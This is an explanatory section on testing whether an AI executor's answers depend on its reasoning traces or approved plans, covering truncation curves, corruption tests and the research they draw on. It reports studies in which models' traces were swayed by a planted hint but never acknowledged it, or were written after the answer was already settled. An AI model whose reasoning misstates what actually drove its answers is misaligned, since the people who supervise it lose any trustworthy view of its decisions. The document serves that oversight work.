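The result also depends on the kind of edit. On the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, altering a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of runs, whereas misleading statements in words did so in at most about 24%. A tester who tries only one kind of edit could miss much of the dependence. For an approved plan, the best edits are those the executor can't identify as errors by checking the other documents in its prompt.

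### Other explanations of a flat curve

Truncation is meant to detect post-hoc reasoning, in which the model settles on its answer before writing the text and then ignores the text. If that happened, altering any part of the text should leave the answer unchanged, which distinguishes post-hoc reasoning from a case where the model used the text but didn't need it. Reading the answer from the model's activations at the start of the trace is weaker evidence of post-hoc reasoning, because a model can hold information that it doesn't use. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case from a task about nested brackets, where a probe could read the nesting depth from Gemma-2-9B's activations with 82% accuracy but the model got none of the problems right.

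The decisive content may also come early. Agreement is then low at the 0% cut, rises after the first step or two and stays high, so a tester who starts cutting at 25% will see a flat curve. In the corruption test in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, the part of the trace up to the boundary always reproduced the full answer when its numbers were intact. Cutting only after the boundary would have suggested that the answer didn't depend on the trace, although it depended on the earlier text. A plan's influence might likewise come entirely from an opening line such as "Use the amended agreement, not the original". Finer cuts near the start will reveal this, as will altering the first steps while leaving the rest in place.

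An executor can also reconstruct the missing steps. Jia and Mu avoid asking for the answer in a new turn because the model could then work it out again from the question. Reading only the next token stops a model from writing the missing steps, but not from doing some of them internally, and some training teaches models to answer from partial traces. With a plan, the tester can often tell from the log whether the executor carried out a deleted step anyway. The tester can also include a legitimate step that no executor would guess, such as leaving out a subsidiary that the lender has agreed to exclude. If answers stay the same when conventional steps are removed but change when this one is, the executor was probably filling in the conventional steps from general knowledge.

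Favoring a default answer has the same effect on the curve. If the full plans lead to "no" for 90 of the bank's 100 questions, an executor that answers "no" to everything without a plan will also have a no-text baseline of 90%, even if it can't assess a loan agreement. Shuffling the choices exposes a preference for one letter, which Bentham and colleagues found in small models. For a yes-or-no question, the tester can reverse the wording and ask whether the agreement prohibits the dividend. An executor with a fixed preference for "no" will answer "no" to both versions, instead of switching to "yes" as it would if it had worked out the answer.

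When there are only a few possible answers, a text can greatly change the model's confidence without changing its choice. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the probability of the final answer over reasoning traces on five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly of commonsense and analytical reasoning. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, this probability shifted markedly even when the answer never changed.

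Ye and colleagues measure shifts in a model's preference between answers using the margin between its score for the correct answer and its score for the strongest alternative. They corrupt one step of a trace, remove the steps after it and calculate the percentage of the margin that is lost. If the margin drops from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%, but the answer stays the same, as it does for any loss below 100%. Llama-3.1-8B's average loss was 84.3% on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems. A same-answer rate could miss most of this effect.

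Gemma-2-9B averaged −52.5 on the same problems, so its margin in favor of the correct answer grew by about half when the trace was damaged. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a lack of dependence on the trace, but it would be more accurate to say that the model was less confident in the correct answer with the intact trace than with the damaged one. The procedure corrupts one step and removes the later ones, and either change could have caused the gain in confidence.

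Finally, an average can hide a minority of questions whose answers depend on the plan. An agreement rate of 90% could mean that ten of the 100 questions always need the plan, or that every question has a 10% chance of a different answer on each run. Running each question 20 times would distinguish these cases. If ten questions need the plan, their answers will disagree in every run, and the answers to the other 90 will always agree. If the changes are random, only about 12 questions will have answers that agree in all 20 runs (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), and almost certainly none will have answers that disagree in all of them. The ten questions that need the plan could be the most important ones, such as those about companies covered by an exception.

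### When a steep curve misleads

A steep curve can also mislead, because a cut can change the answer just by leaving the trace unfinished. To measure this disruption, a tester can delete a sentence that shouldn't matter, such as one that only restates the question. If this changes as many answers as deleting a calculation does, the steep curve is poor evidence that the model was using the calculation.

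An answer stated in the trace can also make the curve steep. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs often became confident only near the end of the trace, frequently at the last step. They suggest that the whole trace was necessary, but copying the stated answer would produce the same late rise in confidence.

Cutting a trace also shortens it, which gives the model fewer tokens to compute with. Lanham and colleagues tested whether extra length helps by replacing the whole trace with rows of dots. Accuracy didn't rise with the number of dots, and it dropped slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. They also had another language model reword the traces, in case the original phrasing carried information that people couldn't see. Accuracy stayed close to that of the original traces on almost all tasks. The benefit of a trace in that model therefore probably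 came from its readable content. Both checks would have to be repeated for a newer model.

Even when an answer depends on the plan's content, it can depend on the wrong part. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the steps that influence an answer with the steps that logically support it, and counts influence from steps that don't support it as unfaithful. The model tended to be less certain about answers with more of this influence. A steep curve may therefore arise partly because an uncertain model's answer changes easily with whatever it reads. The paper found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct, so an answer key won't identify these cases. If deleting "Save the figures in a spreadsheet" from the finance director's plan changed the executor's answer, the answer would depend on the plan in a way she wouldn't want.

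### Dependence without faithfulness

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested directly whether traces that influence an answer are also faithful. They added a cue to each prompt, either a remark that a Stanford professor favored one option or a line of hidden-looking data that gave that option as the answer. When the model switched to the suggested option, they checked whether the cue appeared in its trace as the reason for the switch.

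In two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, confidence in the suggested option often rose during traces that never acknowledged the cue. These traces influenced the answer but left out an important reason for it. In models that had been through reinforcement learning for reasoning, confidence in the suggested option was usually high from the start and stayed there, even when the trace acknowledged the cue. A truncation test would favor the first group's traces that left out the cue over the second group's traces that acknowledged it. The experiment's only check of honesty is whether a trace acknowledges the cue, and a trace that does so can still misdescribe everything else.

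When the same models were given no cue, reasoning changed the answer in 65% of cases for those trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, 24% for the reasoning models and 25% for ordinary assistant models. Someone going by those rates alone might choose a model from the first group for its trustworthy reasoning.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds a similar separation across 56 combinations of models and benchmarks. It measures how often a model is already confident of its answer halfway through a trace, which resembles an early-answering score. It also measures whether the model commits to an answer internally at the same time as the answer appears in its text. The rank correlation between these two measures was 0.048, close to zero. A model can commit early and write the answer early, so its trace can fairly reflect when it committed even if the curve is flat.

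A curve also does not show how a misleading influence entered the reasoning. A hint might cause one badly flawed step or slightly bias many steps. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the model from different points in the trace and compares the answers it reaches, which shows where the sentences encouraged by the hint change the answer.

Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful. They had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, so they could not tell whether they had considered every explanation or how much weight each of their tests deserved. Jia and colleagues' hint experiment provides an independent check for one narrow behavior, and the removal measure did badly on it.

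Bentham and colleagues propose, as future work, a way to examine traces that a capable model doesn't need. A researcher would locate the parameters that store the knowledge in each written step, alter them, and compare the effect on the answer with that of altering random parameters. If the targeted changes affected the answer more, the model was probably using the knowledge in its trace even though it didn't need the written version.

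### What a supervisor may conclude

In the table, a curve is flat if agreement with the full-plan answer is high at every cut, including 0%. Comparing a flat curve with the executor's accuracy without a plan narrows the possible explanations for it. The comparison requires questions with known answers, such as dividend decisions from earlier years.

| Curve | Accuracy with no plan | What the supervisor may conclude | What to check next |
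|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | High | The executor can answer these questions without the plan. It may still use the plan when it has one. | Whether altering the plan changes the answers |
| Flat | Low | Most answers are wrong with or without the plan. | Missing facts, a default answer or a fault in the plan |
| Steep | High | The full plan, or a shortened version of it, turns correct answers into wrong ones. | Whether agreement is low at 0% or only at later cuts |
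| Steep | Low | The executor's answers depend on having the plan, unless the cuts only disrupted it. | Accuracy with the full plan, stated answers and disruption |

If the curve is flat and accuracy is high, the supervisor can expect good answers to similar questions because of the executor's record, not because she approved the plan. That record may not apply if the bank's next question involves an unusual agreement. She could alter the plan to find out whether her instructions could help in that case.

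If the curve is flat and accuracy without the plan is low, accuracy with the full plan must also be low, because it can rise by no more than the share of answers that change. For example, if the executor is right 30% of the time with no plan and 90% of its answers stay the same, its accuracy with the plan is at most 40%. Approving the plan therefore doesn't make the answers reliable. The executor may be missing a document it needs, and adding steps to the plan would not fix that.

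A steep curve combined with high accuracy without the plan is a warning that the plan may be making answers worse. Suppose each question has a single correct answer, 90% of answers are correct with no plan, and only 60% match the answers given with the full plan. Of the 40 answers in 100 that change, at most 10 were wrong without the plan, so at least 30 went from correct to incorrect. Accuracy with the full plan is therefore no higher than 70%. If agreement is high with none of the plan and drops only when part of it is included, the full plan may be fine and the shortened versions are misleading the executor.

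A steep curve best supports approving plans in advance when accuracy is low with a truncated plan and high with the full one, because the plan then supplies something the executor lacks. High accuracy with the full plan is essential because a text can change many answers without improving them, as the 2023 model's traces did on LogiQA. If the director's plans did the same, she would know that the executor was responding to them and that she should look for the fault in the steps she had approved.
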